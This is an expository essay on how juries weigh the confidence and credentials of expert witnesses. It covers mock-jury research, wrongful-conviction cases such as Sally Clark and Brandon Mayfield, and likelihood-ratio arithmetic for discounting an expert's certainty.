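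Jurors who were more satisfied with the expert's explanation convicted more often in every study. Gittings and colleagues conclude that lawyers should look for experts who communicate well. But jurors who already believed the officer was guilty may have been easier to satisfy. The third study tested whether the explanation itself mattered by giving some jurors a less clear, less confident version, in which the expert rambled and kept saying "like". These jurors thought the expert had less expertise, but their verdicts did not differ significantly.

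That result doesn't rule out an effect on verdicts, because the rewriting lowered satisfaction only from 6.06 to 5.67 on a seven-point scale. Even if the whole link between satisfaction and verdicts were causal, a difference that small would raise a conviction rate of 50 per cent to only about 54 per cent. A study of 738 people would probably be too small to detect that.

Displays of knowledge can also make an expert less popular. Parrott, Neal and colleagues (2015), in *Differences in Expert Witness Knowledge*, showed 136 students five-minute films of a psychologist predicting that a murderer would be violent again. In half the films, the psychologist had better credentials, knew the case better and showed more expertise. The students noticed the difference and rated the psychologist's knowledge at 39.8 out of 50 in these films, compared with 36.0 in the others. But they did not find the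 more knowledgeable psychologist more trustworthy, and neither the sentences they chose nor their estimates of how dangerous the murderer was differed significantly.

The students also liked the more knowledgeable psychologist less. This finding is shaky, since its p-value of .02 missed the researchers' .01 threshold for such comparisons. It may also have little to do with knowledge, because the more knowledgeable psychologist said "as far as I know I've never been wrong", which could have sounded arrogant.

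### Experience against scientific testing

Jurors seem to give experience more weight than a doctorate. Palo Alto University's *Experience Trumps Science in Influencing Jurors* summarises two experiments published in 2016 by Jonathan Koehler, Michael Saks and colleagues. In each, a forensic examiner declared a match. The researchers varied the examiner's experience, the technology's sophistication and whether anyone had scientifically tested the technique.

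In the first experiment, people online read a 700-word summary of a case involving either a bite mark or a fingerprint. They thought the evidence was stronger if scientists had tested the technique, but testing did not affect whether they thought the defendant was guilty. The examiner's experience affected both judgements. In the second, more realistic experiment, groups of adults from the community watched a filmed trial about a fingerprint and then deliberated. Experience again made the evidence seem stronger, but scientific testing made no difference. According to Martin and Moore, the examiner's experience did not appear to affect the groups' verdicts.

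Koehler and colleagues go a little too far when they say that jurors' faith in experienced examiners "has no basis in reality". Their experiment contrasted a very experienced examiner with a very inexperienced one, and varied training, casework and court appearances together. Since the first stages of training can matter a great deal, a juror could reasonably prefer a seasoned examiner to a beginner.

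The second group's indifference to scientific testing is harder to defend, since long practice can't make up for a technique that doesn't work. Koehler and colleagues suggest that the jurors may have already assumed fingerprint comparison was reliable, so that only the person doing it mattered. That assumption would have been fairly safe for fingerprints but not for a technique like bite-mark comparison.

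### What people ask about an expert

People can make sensible use of better information about an expert. Martire and her colleagues list eight things that bear on the quality of an expert's opinion. Two are training in the general field and training in the particular task. The others are the expert's own record of accuracy, the evidence behind the opinion, how clearly the expert states it and its limits, whether other experts agree, whether the expert is honest and impartial, and whether anyone in the field can do what the expert claims to do, which they call foundation.

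In an experiment that Martire describes, people read about an expert who had compared a suspect's walk with that of a person on film. When the expert was strong on all eight points, 50 people rated the opinion's persuasiveness at 88 out of 100 on average. When the expert was weak on all eight, another 50 people rated it at 15. Younan and Martire (2021) report in *Likeability and Expert Persuasion* that jurors in this research paid particular attention to the expert's track record, impartiality and agreement with colleagues, so jurors will use a track record if they are given one.

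They may not think to ask whether the technique works, though. When Australian magistrates could request more information about a similar expert, only about 8 per cent of their requests concerned foundation. Nearly all their other requests also concerned items on Martire's list.

Jurors may also mistake skill in one task for skill in another. Martire illustrates this with the 1992 comedy *My Cousin Vinny*, in which an unemployed hairdresser from a family of mechanics gives expert evidence in a murder trial. She proves her knowledge of cars by spotting a trick question about a Chevrolet engine. She admits that she is no expert on tyre marks, but everyone believes her when she uses them to identify the killers' car. In 2017 the US Deputy Attorney General, Rod Rosenstein, cited her to a conference of forensic scientists as an example of how a witness can help a jury without a doctorate or a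 known error rate. But her answer about the engine didn't show that she could read tyre marks. Jurors could make the same mistake with a fire investigator whose real skill is in fighting fires.

### Likeability

A pleasant manner has no obvious connection with accuracy, but it affects how persuasive people find an expert. In earlier experiments, jurors found likeable experts more credible. But the likeable expert in those studies also spoke modestly about the limits of his knowledge, which could have been a good reason to trust him. The jurors also had little other information for judging the experts.

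Younan and Martire gave 456 people much more information about a psychologist who had assessed a convicted murderer. The stronger psychologist had 14 years of relevant experience, had interviewed the murderer for 15 hours and had scored 90 to 94 per cent in tests of accuracy. The weaker one had two years' general practice and no test results, had interviewed him for half an hour and already knew him. Each was either friendly and humble or arrogant and rude. The second study added a neutral version. These are the average ratings of persuasiveness, out of 100:

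| Study and manner | Stronger psychologist | Weaker psychologist |
|---|---|---|
| First study, likeable | 84.5 | 62.7 |
| First study, dislikeable | 72.8 | 47.9 |
| Second study, likeable | 80.6 | 66.9 |
| Second study, neutral | 83.5 | 62.8 |
| Second study, dislikeable | 69.1 | 53.2 |

The quality of the evidence mattered more than the psychologist's manner, but jurors penalised rudeness whether the evidence was strong or weak. In the second study, a rude psychologist with strong evidence scored only about two points more than a likeable one with weak evidence. Being friendly gave no advantage over being neutral, so rudeness may hurt experts more than charm helps them.

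The jurors also gave a surprising amount of credit to a psychologist whose accuracy nobody had tested and who had spent half an hour with a man he already knew. The psychologist's average rating was above 60 except when he was rude.

Neither the expert's manner nor the quality of the expert's evidence reliably affected the sentence. In the first study, 39 per cent of those who heard the stronger psychologist chose death, compared with 25 per cent of those who heard the weaker one. In the second, the figures were almost equal, at 27 and 26 per cent. It is reassuring that rudeness had no reliable effect, but the quality of the evidence should have mattered more, because the law made the sentence depend on whether the defendant would be dangerous.

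### Testing the remedies

A useful remedy has to help jurors tell good experts from poor ones. Suppose jurors believe 80 per cent of both good and poor experts, and a warning reduces both figures to 60. The warning has made jurors more sceptical, but no better at choosing whom to believe. They would have improved if they still believed 80 per cent of the good experts but only 40 per cent of the poor ones.

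Telling jurors how an expert has done in tests can help them. In a CSAFE study published in 2020, William Crozier and colleagues had about 1,400 people read about a trial that relied mainly on a forensic examiner's evidence. Jurors who learned that the examiner had done badly in blind tests convicted less often than those who heard nothing about tests. A good score did not increase convictions. This suggests that jurors assume an examiner is highly proficient unless they hear otherwise, so not mentioning the tests helps examiners with poor scores. In a second experiment of similar size, cross-examination made jurors even less willing to convict on a low-scoring examiner's evidence.

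Cross-examination without such facts seems less effective. Valez and colleagues report that jurors often miss flaws in an expert's research, even after a strong conventional cross-examination. A 2015 study by Austin and Kovera found that questioning can help if it also explains why a flaw matters. For example, a lawyer who points out that a fire investigator's study had no comparison group might also have to explain that accidental fires could leave the same marks.

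When an opposing expert testified in research by Levett and Kovera, jurors took the disagreement as a sign that both experts were biased and discounted both. An opposing expert helped more in a study by Jones and Kovera, where the expert used a visual aid to take jurors through the other side's research step by step. The Association for Psychological Science's *Making Science Clear in Court* says that cross-examination and opposing experts help jurors see flaws only some of the time. Valerie Hans, who studies juries, proposes letting jurors take notes and ask questions, and giving them tutorials on scientific evidence.

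Warnings from the judge have often had little effect on mock jurors. In a 2015 experiment by Joseph Eastwood and Jiana Caldwell, a forensic expert overstated what a hair comparison could prove. Mock jurors were more likely to acquit when a defence expert explained the limits of the method, but instructions from the judge had no effect on verdicts.

A warning can also make jurors doubt good evidence. In another 2015 experiment, Athan Papailiou and colleagues showed 335 mock jurors a 35-minute murder trial that turned on either a strong or a weak eyewitness identification. Jurors who heard New Jersey's detailed instruction on the weaknesses of eyewitness memory convicted much less often than those who heard a standard instruction, but they discounted strong identifications as much as weak ones. A general warning that experts tend to be overconfident could likewise lead jurors to discount a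 well-calibrated expert.

### How far the results carry over to real trials

Many of the volunteers were unlike ordinary jurors. Those in the studies by Cramer and Parrott were mostly white female students aged about 19, all at universities in the American South or a single large public university. Age and education may not matter much, since Younan and Martire found broadly similar results for students and people recruited online. But only about 6 per cent of the students in Cramer's study ruled out the death penalty, compared with 22 to 36 per cent in other samples.

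The studies are also less varied than they might seem, because Cramer, Parrott, and Younan and Martire all adapted the same script, in which a psychologist predicts that a murderer will be violent again. Jurors may react differently to an expert who explains how a fire began, because most people have their own ideas about whether a murderer is dangerous but few have any about burn patterns.

A five-minute film can make one feature of the witness stand out more than it would over days of testimony. But it also gives an overconfident expert little time to make a mistake, and jurors who see only one expert have no other to compare them with. Parrott and colleagues accept that their students might have cared more about the difference in knowledge if the two versions of the psychologist had testified against each other.

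Most of the volunteers also decided alone. Discussion might help jurors notice that they had relied on an expert's title, or it might let one impressed juror persuade the rest. In Koehler's filmed trial, deliberation changed the verdicts of almost one juror in five, nearly always from guilty to not guilty, but hardly changed what jurors thought of the forensic evidence. In another of Schweitzer's experiments, jurors initially paid little attention to the possibility that other evidence might clear the defendant, but after deliberation this possibility influenced them as much as the forensic scientist's experience did.

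Researchers can sometimes experiment on real juries. In Arizona, they randomly chose which juries could discuss the evidence before the end of the trial, although they had trouble keeping the assignment random. But no court could give a real expert a false doctorate or tell him to sound unsure, so evidence about credentials and confidence will have to come mainly from mock trials.

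## Court cases in which certainty or eminence misled

Judges and public inquiries have reviewed cases in which an expert's certainty or standing misled people. They could read the transcripts and laboratory records, and sometimes question the experts, so they could often work out how the mistake happened.

### One in 73 million

In November 1999 an English jury, by a majority of ten to two, convicted Sally Clark, a solicitor, of murdering her baby sons. Christopher had died at 11 weeks in 1996 and Harry at 8 weeks in 1998. Nobody had noticed any sign of abuse while they were alive, so the verdict depended on medical evidence. Sir Roy Meadow, an eminent paediatrician, told the jury that the chance of two cot deaths (sudden, unexplained deaths of babies) in a family like the Clarks' was 1 in 73 million.

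A study of infant deaths put the chance of one cot death in such a family at 1 in 8,543, and the calculation squared this to get about 1 in 73 million. According to the Court of Appeal's *Clark, R v* (2003), Meadow compared the odds to backing long-odds winners of the Grand National horse race year after year. The jury also heard that two such deaths would happen in the same family only about once a century.

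The chance of two events is the chance of the first multiplied by the chance of the second given that the first has happened. Squaring 1 in 8,543 is therefore correct only if the deaths are independent, meaning that a first cot death makes a second no more likely. But brothers share many of their genes and usually a home, so whatever contributed to the first death may still be there for the second child. A defence expert, Professor Berry, objected to the multiplication at the trial. The answer changes a great deal if he was right:

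| Chance of a second cot death after a first | Chance of two in one family |
|---|---|
| 1 in 8,543 | 1 in 73 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 8.5 million |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 850,000 |

After Christopher's death, Clark had received counselling under a scheme for parents who have lost a baby to cot death. The Court of Appeal pointed out that the scheme would be a waste of effort if a second death were really so unlikely.

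Even a correct figure would have been the chance that a family chosen in advance would lose two babies to cot death, not the probability that Clark was innocent. The jurors already knew that two babies had died and had to decide why, and it is also very rare for a parent to murder two babies. If 1 family in 73 million loses two babies to cot death and 1 in 220 million loses two to murder, then among families with two deaths of either kind, the innocent outnumber the guilty by three to one. A mother about whom the jury knew nothing else would have a 75 per cent chance of being innocent.

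In *The numbers game*, published in The Lawyer about two months after the trial, Peter Fleming, a co-author of the study, complained that the prosecution had used the figure out of context. *Acquittal was just a chance in 73 million*, in Times Higher Education, reports that the Royal Statistical Society told the lord chancellor there was "no statistical basis" for the number, and that the mathematician Ray Hill wrote a paper called "Why Sally Clark is, probably, innocent".

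Meadow was eminent in children's medicine but made a mistake in statistics, which fits Kahneman and Klein's idea of fractionated expertise well. At the trial, nobody asked the judge to consider whether the jury should hear the figure. The judge tried to play it down, but the appeal judges suspected that it still had a major effect. Nobody can know whether the jurors believed it because of who Meadow was or because the number was so large and exact.

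### The results that nobody else saw

The Court of Appeal quashed both convictions in January 2003, mainly because of a different expert, Alan Williams, the pathologist who examined both babies. Williams had at first attributed Christopher's death to a chest infection. After deciding that Harry had been shaken to death, he reviewed Christopher's case and concluded that this death was also unnatural, with signs of smothering.

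Williams said he had found small bruises on Christopher's body. Defence doctors doubted that they were bruises, because he had not cut into any of them to check. The prosecution replied that Williams was an experienced pathologist and was in no doubt, so cutting was unnecessary. It relied on his experience and confidence in place of a test that could have shown whether he was right.

Laboratory tests had also found bacteria in several samples from Harry, including the fluid around his brain and spinal cord. Williams knew this but did not mention it in his statements or evidence, and the lawyers on both sides were unaware of it. When the jurors asked whether there were blood tests for Harry, Williams returned to the witness box and gave answers that were accurate but left out the unusual results.

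The appeal judges accepted that Williams genuinely believed both deaths were unnatural, and that he may have thought he could safely discount the results. But they said his approach amounted to "If I can discount it, nobody else need consider it". Other experts can dispute an overconfident opinion when they hear it, but Williams did not mention the results, so they did not know there was anything to dispute.

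An earlier appeal had failed in 2000. Those judges disapproved of the way the jury heard the statistic, but they thought the remaining evidence was overwhelming. They didn't know about the bacteria either. When the results reached the court at the later appeal, one professor thought infection could have killed Harry, and a specialist for the prosecution thought it had not. The judges found the two equally impressive and said they would have struggled to choose between them. They didn't have to choose, because it was enough that a jury might have believed the professor.

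### A leading expert with little forensic training

In Ontario, Charles Smith practised paediatric forensic pathology, which involves working out whether a child's death was a crime. The Goudge Inquiry's *Commissioner's Statement* (2008) says that for more than a decade people saw him as one of Canada's leading experts in the field. Yet he had little forensic expertise, and he himself called his training "woefully inadequate".

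Judge Stephen Goudge, who led the inquiry, found that Smith had become a leading expert largely because nobody else had the training and experience to challenge him. In a field that small, being the most eminent person may mean very little. Each new case also made Smith more experienced and better known, whether or not his opinion was right.

The Affected Families Group's *Final Closing Submissions* describes a 12-year-old girl in Timmins who was charged with manslaughter after Smith concluded that a younger child, Amber, had died from shaking. The judge acquitted her in 1991. William Mullins-Johnson spent 12 years in prison after being convicted of murdering his four-year-old niece. A court quashed his conviction in 2007. According to press reports quoted in Overlawyered's *Ontario forensic pathologist scandal* (2008), Smith's supervisors "actively protected" him despite warning signs. They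 could have checked his work as no juror could, but they too seem to have trusted him. Goudge therefore blamed the system as well as Smith, according to CMAJ's *Judge urges better training and standards for pathologists* (2008).

The coroner's office had Smith's old cases reviewed, including 45 child autopsies in which he had found the death criminally suspicious. Canadian Lawyer's *Forensic foray* reports that the review questioned his conclusions in 20 of the 45, and that 13 of those 20 cases had led to convictions.

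### "One hundred percent and absolute"

James Grigson expressed more extreme certainty than Meadow or Smith, and the lawyers challenged it openly. In 1978 a Texas jury convicted Thomas Barefoot of murdering a police officer. To sentence him to death, it had to find a probability that he would commit further violence and be a continuing threat to society. The prosecution called two psychiatrists, Grigson and John Holbrook, who had neither examined Barefoot nor asked to.

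Instead, a lawyer asked Holbrook and Grigson each to assume a set of facts about Barefoot, including four convictions for non-violent offences, a bad reputation, an escape from jail and the murder itself. Holbrook said there was a probability of further violence. Grigson put the chance at "one hundred percent and absolute". He rated the severity of Barefoot's personality disorder "above ten" on a scale of one to ten. The jury took an hour to decide.

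Grigson supported his opinion by saying he had examined between thirty and forty thousand people, at least 300 of whom faced murder charges. Even 30,000 would mean about six people every working day for twenty years. More importantly, the figure doesn't show how many of his predictions came true. Holbrook gave the jury a slightly better reason to trust him. He said he had taken a job in the prison system partly to see whether his earlier opinions had been accurate, but jurors would still have needed to know how many were.

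The American Psychiatric Association told the Supreme Court that research showed psychiatrists were wrong in about two out of three predictions of long-term violence. When Barefoot's lawyer had raised such studies at the trial, Grigson said he was unfamiliar with most of them and that only a small minority of psychiatrists accepted their conclusions. He denied that the Association accepted them.

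A prediction that is wrong two times in three can still be informative. Suppose that one prisoner in ten would be violent again, but one in three of those whom a psychiatrist calls dangerous would be. The psychiatrist's prediction then raises the odds of violence from 1:9 to 1:2, a likelihood ratio of 4.5. But a juror who accepted "one hundred percent" would treat a probability of 33 per cent as a certainty. Justice Harry Blackmun argued in dissent that a layperson with the relevant statistics could predict at least as well, so the psychiatrists might not have added even this much information.

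In *Barefoot v. Estelle* (1983), a majority of the U.S. Supreme Court upheld Barefoot's death sentence. Justice Byron White gave several reasons for letting juries hear psychiatrists' predictions of dangerousness. The Court had already accepted that jurors could predict dangerousness without experts, so he saw little sense in ruling that psychiatrists alone knew too little to do so. Excluding their testimony would also cast doubt on other decisions that rely on such predictions, including whether to confine a mental patient. White added that the ordinary rules of evidence admit relevant testimony and let the fact-finder decide how much weight to give it, and that the defence could cross-examine the psychiatrists and call others who disagreed. He noted that the American Psychiatric Association did not say psychiatrists were always wrong about dangerousness, "only most of the time".

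He also thought extreme certainty would be easy to attack. At a later hearing, another psychiatrist said that a doctor who claimed to be 100 per cent sure without examining the patient would lose his hospital post "for his arrogance". White noted that Barefoot's lawyers could have given the jury similar evidence. They had called no expert at the trial. Texas law allowed a poor defendant $500 for investigation and expert testimony.

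The mock-jury research gives some support to White's argument, because witnesses who express certainty can lose credibility when a mistake comes to light. But jurors cannot find out during a trial whether a prediction about the next twenty years is wrong. White's argument also depends on jurors using the studies properly. Barefoot's jurors had heard about some of the research and still answered yes, though perhaps because of the murder and his record.

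Nobody can say that Grigson's prediction about Barefoot was wrong, because Texas executed Barefoot in 1984, but the research contradicts Grigson's claim to know for certain. *Their Futures, So Full of Dread* (Perlin, 2024) calls the ruling in *Barefoot v. Estelle* the Court's most roundly criticised criminal procedure decision in modern history.

### Four examiners and one fingerprint

Second opinions do not always protect against an overconfident expert. The FBI wrongly linked Brandon Mayfield, an Oregon lawyer, to the 2004 Madrid train bombings, and four experienced examiners attributed a fingerprint on a bag of detonators to him. Green declared the match first, a second examiner verified it, and the head of the unit agreed. The fourth, Kenneth Moses, came from outside the FBI and was appointed by the court after Mayfield's own lawyers selected him.

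The print belonged to a man called Daoud. After the Spanish police identified him, the FBI examined his prints and withdrew its identification of Mayfield. Mayfield had spent 14 days in custody, and the FBI formally apologised, according to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General. Without Daoud's prints, there might never have been proof that all four examiners were wrong.

*A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case* (2006), by the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General, attributes the error partly to bad luck. Green had found Mayfield through a computer search of prints from more than 47 million people. Such a search picks out the closest candidates whether or not the right person is among them. Mayfield's print shared as many as ten similarly placed details with Daoud's. Moses said he had never seen or read of two people's prints sharing even eight.

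But Green had marked 15 matching details. The other five were not on Daoud's finger and were blurred or ambiguous in the print from the bag. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General found little or no support for them in that print alone, and none was among the seven details Green had recorded before he saw Mayfield's prints. The office concluded that the FBI examiners had reasoned backwards, using Mayfield's clear print to decide what the unclear one showed. A third of the apparent agreement therefore came from assuming the prints matched. Examiners also overlooked what the Inspector General called "important differences" between the prints, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Report Says Mistaken Arrest Was Due to FBI's Sloppy Work* (2006).

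A panel of outside fingerprint experts thought that knowing Green's answer had "tainted" the two later FBI examinations. Moses also knew the FBI's conclusion, and said his mind shifted "toward agreement with the Bureau's identification" once he had found eight shared details. Agreement among four examiners is much weaker evidence when they know each other's conclusions.

The errors of examiners who work separately may not be independent, just as two cot deaths in one family may not be. Suppose 1 in 100 pairs of prints from different people look confusingly similar, and each examiner wrongly declares a match for 1 in 10 of those pairs and for none of the others. Each examiner is then wrong about 1 pair in 1,000. If the first examiner makes a mistake, the pair must be a confusing one, so the second has a 1 in 10 chance of making the same mistake, even without knowing the first one's answer.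 Both will be wrong about 1 pair in 10,000, whereas treating their errors as independent and squaring 1 in 1,000 would give 1 in a million.

The panel recommended that some second examiners not know the first conclusion. This would stop them from deferring to a colleague, but similar prints could still mislead both examiners. How often that happens is uncertain, since no false positive recurred in the 2025 fingerprint study. But Ken Smith, a member of the panel, had come across 25 to 30 mistaken identifications in 14 years on a certification board, and all but one involved a computer search. That suggests searches are dangerous, but measuring the danger would also require counting the correct identifications they produced.

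### Bite marks in Louisiana

Jimmie Duncan's case is still unresolved. In 1998 a Louisiana jury convicted him of murdering his girlfriend's 23-month-old daughter, Haley Oliveaux, and he spent 27 years on death row. Michael West, a dentist, and Steven Hayne, a pathologist, gave evidence for the state, including an analysis of supposed bite marks. The Death Penalty Information Center's *Louisiana Supreme Court Affirms Lower Court's Vacatur and Factual Innocence Finding* (2026) reports that nine other prisoners convicted partly on inaccurate evidence of this kind from the two men have been freed. West and Hayne had gained experience and standing through regular work as state experts, but they were still unreliable.

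In April 2025 Judge Alvin Sharp vacated the conviction after experts testified that the bite-mark analysis was "not scientifically defensible". Other new evidence suggested that Haley had accidentally drowned in the bath. The state's Supreme Court upheld his ruling on 29 June 2026, saying that the new evidence had undermined the core of the prosecution's case and that this was not "a renewed 'battle of the experts'", as ABA Journal's *ABA connects death row inmate to pro bono attorneys who help free* (2026) reports.

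Webster and Flynn (2026) write in *He Spent 27 Years on Death Row as a Wrongfully Convicted Man* that the two experts in the case appeared to have fabricated key evidence. If they did, the case is a poor example of a sincere expert being too sure, though it still shows that credentials can get a bad opinion accepted.

Duncan has been out of prison since late 2025, but he could face another trial. Webster and Flynn reported in August that the district attorney, Steve Tew, had until the following June to decide whether to retry him. On 21 October, French (2026) reported in *After Finding a Man on Death Row Innocent, a Judge Wants to* that Tew was trying to revive the case and had demanded DNA samples from Duncan and from Haley's mother, who believes Duncan is innocent. Tew had about three months left in office, so his successor will probably inherit the case.

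### Cases chosen because they went wrong

People know about these cases because something went wrong in them. The cases can show how people rely on an expert's standing or certainty in place of a check that somebody should have made, but not how often confident or eminent experts are wrong. A collection of mistakes would look the same whether such experts erred once in a hundred cases or once in three.

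They can't even show that certainty is a bad sign. Suppose experts give 1,000 opinions in court:

| How the expert sounds | Opinions | Wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain | 900 | 45 | 5% |
| Doubtful | 100 | 20 | 20% |

The experts who sounded certain were a quarter as likely to be wrong as the others. They made 45 of the 65 mistakes, or 69 per cent, only because they gave most of the opinions. An inquiry that looked only at the mistakes might well conclude, wrongly, that certainty was to blame.

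The mistakes that become public are also unrepresentative of all mistakes. Clark's appeal succeeded because the laboratory records still existed, and Mayfield's release depended on someone finding the man who had left the print. Many other errors must leave no such proof. If an eminent pathologist wrongly decides that a murdered child died naturally, there may be no trial, appeal or inquiry to reveal the mistake.

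The review of Smith's work comes closer to measuring an error rate, because it covered a defined group of autopsies and not just cases already known to have gone wrong. The reviewers had doubts about 20 of the 45 (44 per cent). But the review covered only one pathologist, and only deaths that he had called suspicious. To learn how often eminent pathologists are wrong, reviewers would need a random sample of all the cases handled by many of them.

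## How to discount confidence and credentials

A fact-finder almost never has a random sample of an expert's past cases, but has to decide anyway. The juror in the arson trial has to go on the two experts' CVs, ways of speaking and reasons. Research on experts gives rough figures for how much weight some of these deserve, and a fact-finder can use simple arithmetic to turn those figures into a judgement about a particular opinion.

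### Credentials as a threshold

Credentials are most useful for deciding whom to listen to, because further differences among qualified experts predict little. When two clinicians were compared, the more experienced one did better only about 54 or 55 times in 100, or odds of about 1.2 to 1. If the two fire investigators were otherwise equal, a juror could reasonably lean towards the professor, but almost any real difference in their evidence should outweigh that.

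Credentials also cannot fill a gap between the evidence and the conclusion. In *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), a man's experts blamed industrial chemicals for his lung cancer. One of the studies they relied on had found a different cancer in infant mice. As the National Academies explain, the Supreme Court held that only the experts' say-so connected the studies to their conclusion, and that the trial judge could exclude their testimony. When a judge does admit an expert's opinion, a juror can similarly ask how much of it would still be convincing if an anonymous investigator had written it.

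The threshold for testifying as an expert can also be low. In a 2018 case, a trial judge rejected an environmental expert who had mainly dealt with hazardous waste from commercial and industrial sites, because the dispute was about sewage from apartment buildings. The appeal court thought the expert's broader experience, which included residential sewage systems, was enough. That may be a sensible rule about who can testify, but the mismatch still matters when jurors weigh the testimony, because a rival expert with fewer years in the profession could easily have more experience of the problem in dispute.

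### What a confident manner is worth

Kahneman advises against accepting confident professionals' view of themselves without an independent reason to think they know what they are talking about. He admits that this is hard, because overconfident professionals are sincere and look like experts. It helps to work out how much their confidence should count.

Suppose that experts give 400 opinions, of which half are right, and that they sound confident about half. Suppose also that confidence and accuracy correlate at .15, the average that Miller and colleagues found for clinicians. The opinions then divide like this:

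| How the expert sounds | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | 115 | 85 |
| Hesitant | 85 | 115 |

A confident opinion is right 57.5 per cent of the time. Since 115 of the 200 right opinions were confident and 85 of the 200 wrong ones were, the likelihood ratio is 115/85, or about 1.35. The ends of the correlation's confidence interval, .06 and .24, give ratios of about 1.1 and 1.6.

In the arson trial, the professor is confident and his rival is hesitant. If exactly one of them is right, and the odds start even, the professor's confidence multiplies the odds in his favour by 1.35, and his rival's hesitation multiplies them by 1.35 again. The result is odds of about 1.8 to 1, or a 65 per cent chance that the professor is right. This assumes that the two experts' confidence is related only through their accuracy.

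Even 65 per cent is probably too high. Lawyers choose witnesses partly for their manner and then prepare them, which weakens the link between sounding sure and being right. If that halved the correlation, the figure would fall to about 57 per cent, compared with 100 per cent for a juror who took the professor's "certain" literally.

### Test results on the same task

A record of performance on the task in question can be worth far more than a confident manner. In *Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999), the US Supreme Court said that a judge may sometimes need to ask how often an engineer's experience-based method has produced wrong answers. The Court also gave the example of a perfume tester who can distinguish 140 odours at a sniff. It would be easy to test such a witness's skill by handing over some unlabelled bottles and counting the correct answers, and the tester's years in the perfume trade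 would then hardly matter.

A test of an expert's accuracy has to resemble the task the expert performs. A high score on clear fingerprints, for example, is weak evidence of accuracy on smudged ones. Jurors also need to know from the test how often the expert reports a match when there is one and how often the expert reports a match when there isn't.

Suppose an examiner reports a match for 90 per cent of pairs that come from the same source and 1 per cent of pairs that do not, so the likelihood ratio of a reported match is 90. If the odds that the defendant left the mark were 1 to 100 before the comparison, a reported match raises them to 90 to 100, a probability of about 47 per cent.

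Counting cases shows why this is right, though it may seem too low for an examiner who makes so few mistakes. In 10,100 comparisons with those odds, 100 pairs match and 10,000 do not. The examiner reports 90 true matches and 100 false ones, so 90 of the 190 reported matches are correct.

If the examiner sounds certain in all 190 cases, that certainty gives the juror no reason to change the probability. If it were instead as informative as in the last example, and added information beyond the match itself, the juror would multiply the odds by another 1.35, raising the probability to about 55 per cent.

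For a match to justify 99 per cent confidence from the same starting point, the ratio would have to be 9,900. An examiner who detected 90 per cent of true matches could then make only about one false match in 11,000 non-matching comparisons. It would take about 33,000 such comparisons without an error to show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate was that low. The FBI Laboratory's firearms study included fewer than 3,000 for bullets, and examiners made 20 errors on them.

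### Correcting an estimate

Many experts give a figure instead of choosing between two answers. In *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011), Kahneman recommends moving such predictions towards the average for similar cases by multiplying their distance from that average by the correlation, as with the Israeli officer candidates.

Suppose an accountant testifies that a fire cost a business 10 million dollars. Comparable businesses lost 4 million on average, and estimates like this one correlate .3 with actual losses. The corrected estimate is

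4 + 0.3 × (10 − 4) = 5.8 million.

If the other side's accountant says 1 million, the same correction gives 3.1 million. Correcting both experts' figures narrows the gap between them from 9 million to 2.7 million.

The formula assumes that experts' estimates have the same average and spread as real losses. Claimants' experts may well estimate too high. If their estimates average 6 million where the real losses average 4 million, the accountant's figure is only 4 million above the experts' average, and the corrected estimate falls to 4 + 0.3 × 4 = 5.2 million.

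The corrected figure is still very uncertain. If losses among comparable businesses have a standard deviation of 3 million, an estimate that correlates .3 with the true loss reduces it only to 3 × √(1 − 0.3²), or about 2.9 million. An accountant whose estimates are that unreliable should not give a range as narrow as 9.5 to 10.5 million.

The average and the correlation are hard to find, because jurors can't look them up and a judge might not admit evidence about other businesses. If this business was three times as large as the others, their average loss is also the wrong place to start. But the correction shows that jurors who accept the accountant's figure as it stands are assuming that such estimates correlate perfectly with the truth. If a document such as a set of audited accounts supports the 10 million, jurors can rely on that and correct the figure much less.

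### What would have changed the opinion?

An opinion is evidence only to the extent that the expert would have said something else if the facts had been different. Suppose an investigator calls 95 per cent of deliberate fires deliberate, but also 80 per cent of accidental ones. The likelihood ratio is about 1.2, so his saying "deliberate" should hardly change anyone's mind. A juror will rarely know these percentages, but a lawyer can ask the investigator what findings would have led him to the opposite conclusion and whether he looked for them.

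The tyre expert in *Kumho* shows why the question is useful. He had devised his own four signs for ruling out causes of tyre failure other than a defect, such as driving with too little air. Some of those signs pointed to too little air, but he discounted them and blamed a defect. The trial judge excluded his opinion and the Supreme Court agreed, noting that nobody had argued he would have reached the same conclusion on the same grounds in a report to Michelin, the tyre maker he used to work for.

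An expert can prepare a good answer to this question as easily as to any other, so the answer is more convincing if the file shows that the expert ran the test before knowing how it would turn out. For instance, the younger investigator might have sent debris to a laboratory to look for petrol and written down beforehand that a positive result would change her mind. In the Clark case, by contrast, the pathologist who reported bruises on Christopher's body never cut into them to check.

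### Goldman's five sources

Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that a novice might use to choose between two experts: their arguments, agreement from other experts, appraisals of their expertise (including formal credentials), their interests and biases, and their track records. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, accepts that people use these but doubts they can settle a persistent dispute. He thinks judging any of them well takes expertise that the novice lacks.

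A juror usually can't check experts' technical claims about burn patterns, but Goldman thinks the juror can still learn from how the experts respond to each other. If one expert answers every objection and the other keeps leaving objections unanswered, the first probably knows more. He warns that quick, smooth answers may come from coaching. Levy expects well-prepared debaters to outshine real experts every time, unless the experts are skilled debaters too. A juror could reduce the problem by comparing written reports, where speed and polish matter less, and noting which points each expert never answered.

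Agreement from other experts is where the mathematics matters most. Suppose that experts X and Y both say a fire was deliberate. The likelihood ratio for their joint opinion is

[P(X | deliberate) / P(X | accidental)] × [P(Y | X, deliberate) / P(Y | X, accidental)].

The second fraction is how often Y agrees with X when X is right, divided by how often Y agrees when X is wrong. Suppose X's opinion has a ratio of 3. If Y would agree 80 per cent of the time whether X is right or wrong, the second fraction is 1 and Y's agreement adds nothing. If Y would agree 80 per cent of the time when X is right but only 40 per cent when X is wrong, the fraction is 2 and the joint ratio rises to 6.

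Y's agreement with X can add evidence even if Y doesn't work in complete isolation, as long as Y would have caught a mistake by X. Goldman points out that Y could hear X's reasons, think of objections that X had missed, and agree only after finding that the objections fail. By the same reasoning, a small group of reliable, independent experts can outweigh a larger group who all follow one leader.

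Coady argues in *When experts disagree* that Goldman's principle about non-independent opinions is not true in general, and that Goldman's formal argument for it rests on an illegitimate assumption. The arithmetic holds if Y is equally likely to agree with X whether X is right or wrong, but that may not be true of every follower. Someone who always repeats a colleague's opinion may have chosen that colleague for good reasons, and a juror could then learn something about the colleague from that choice.

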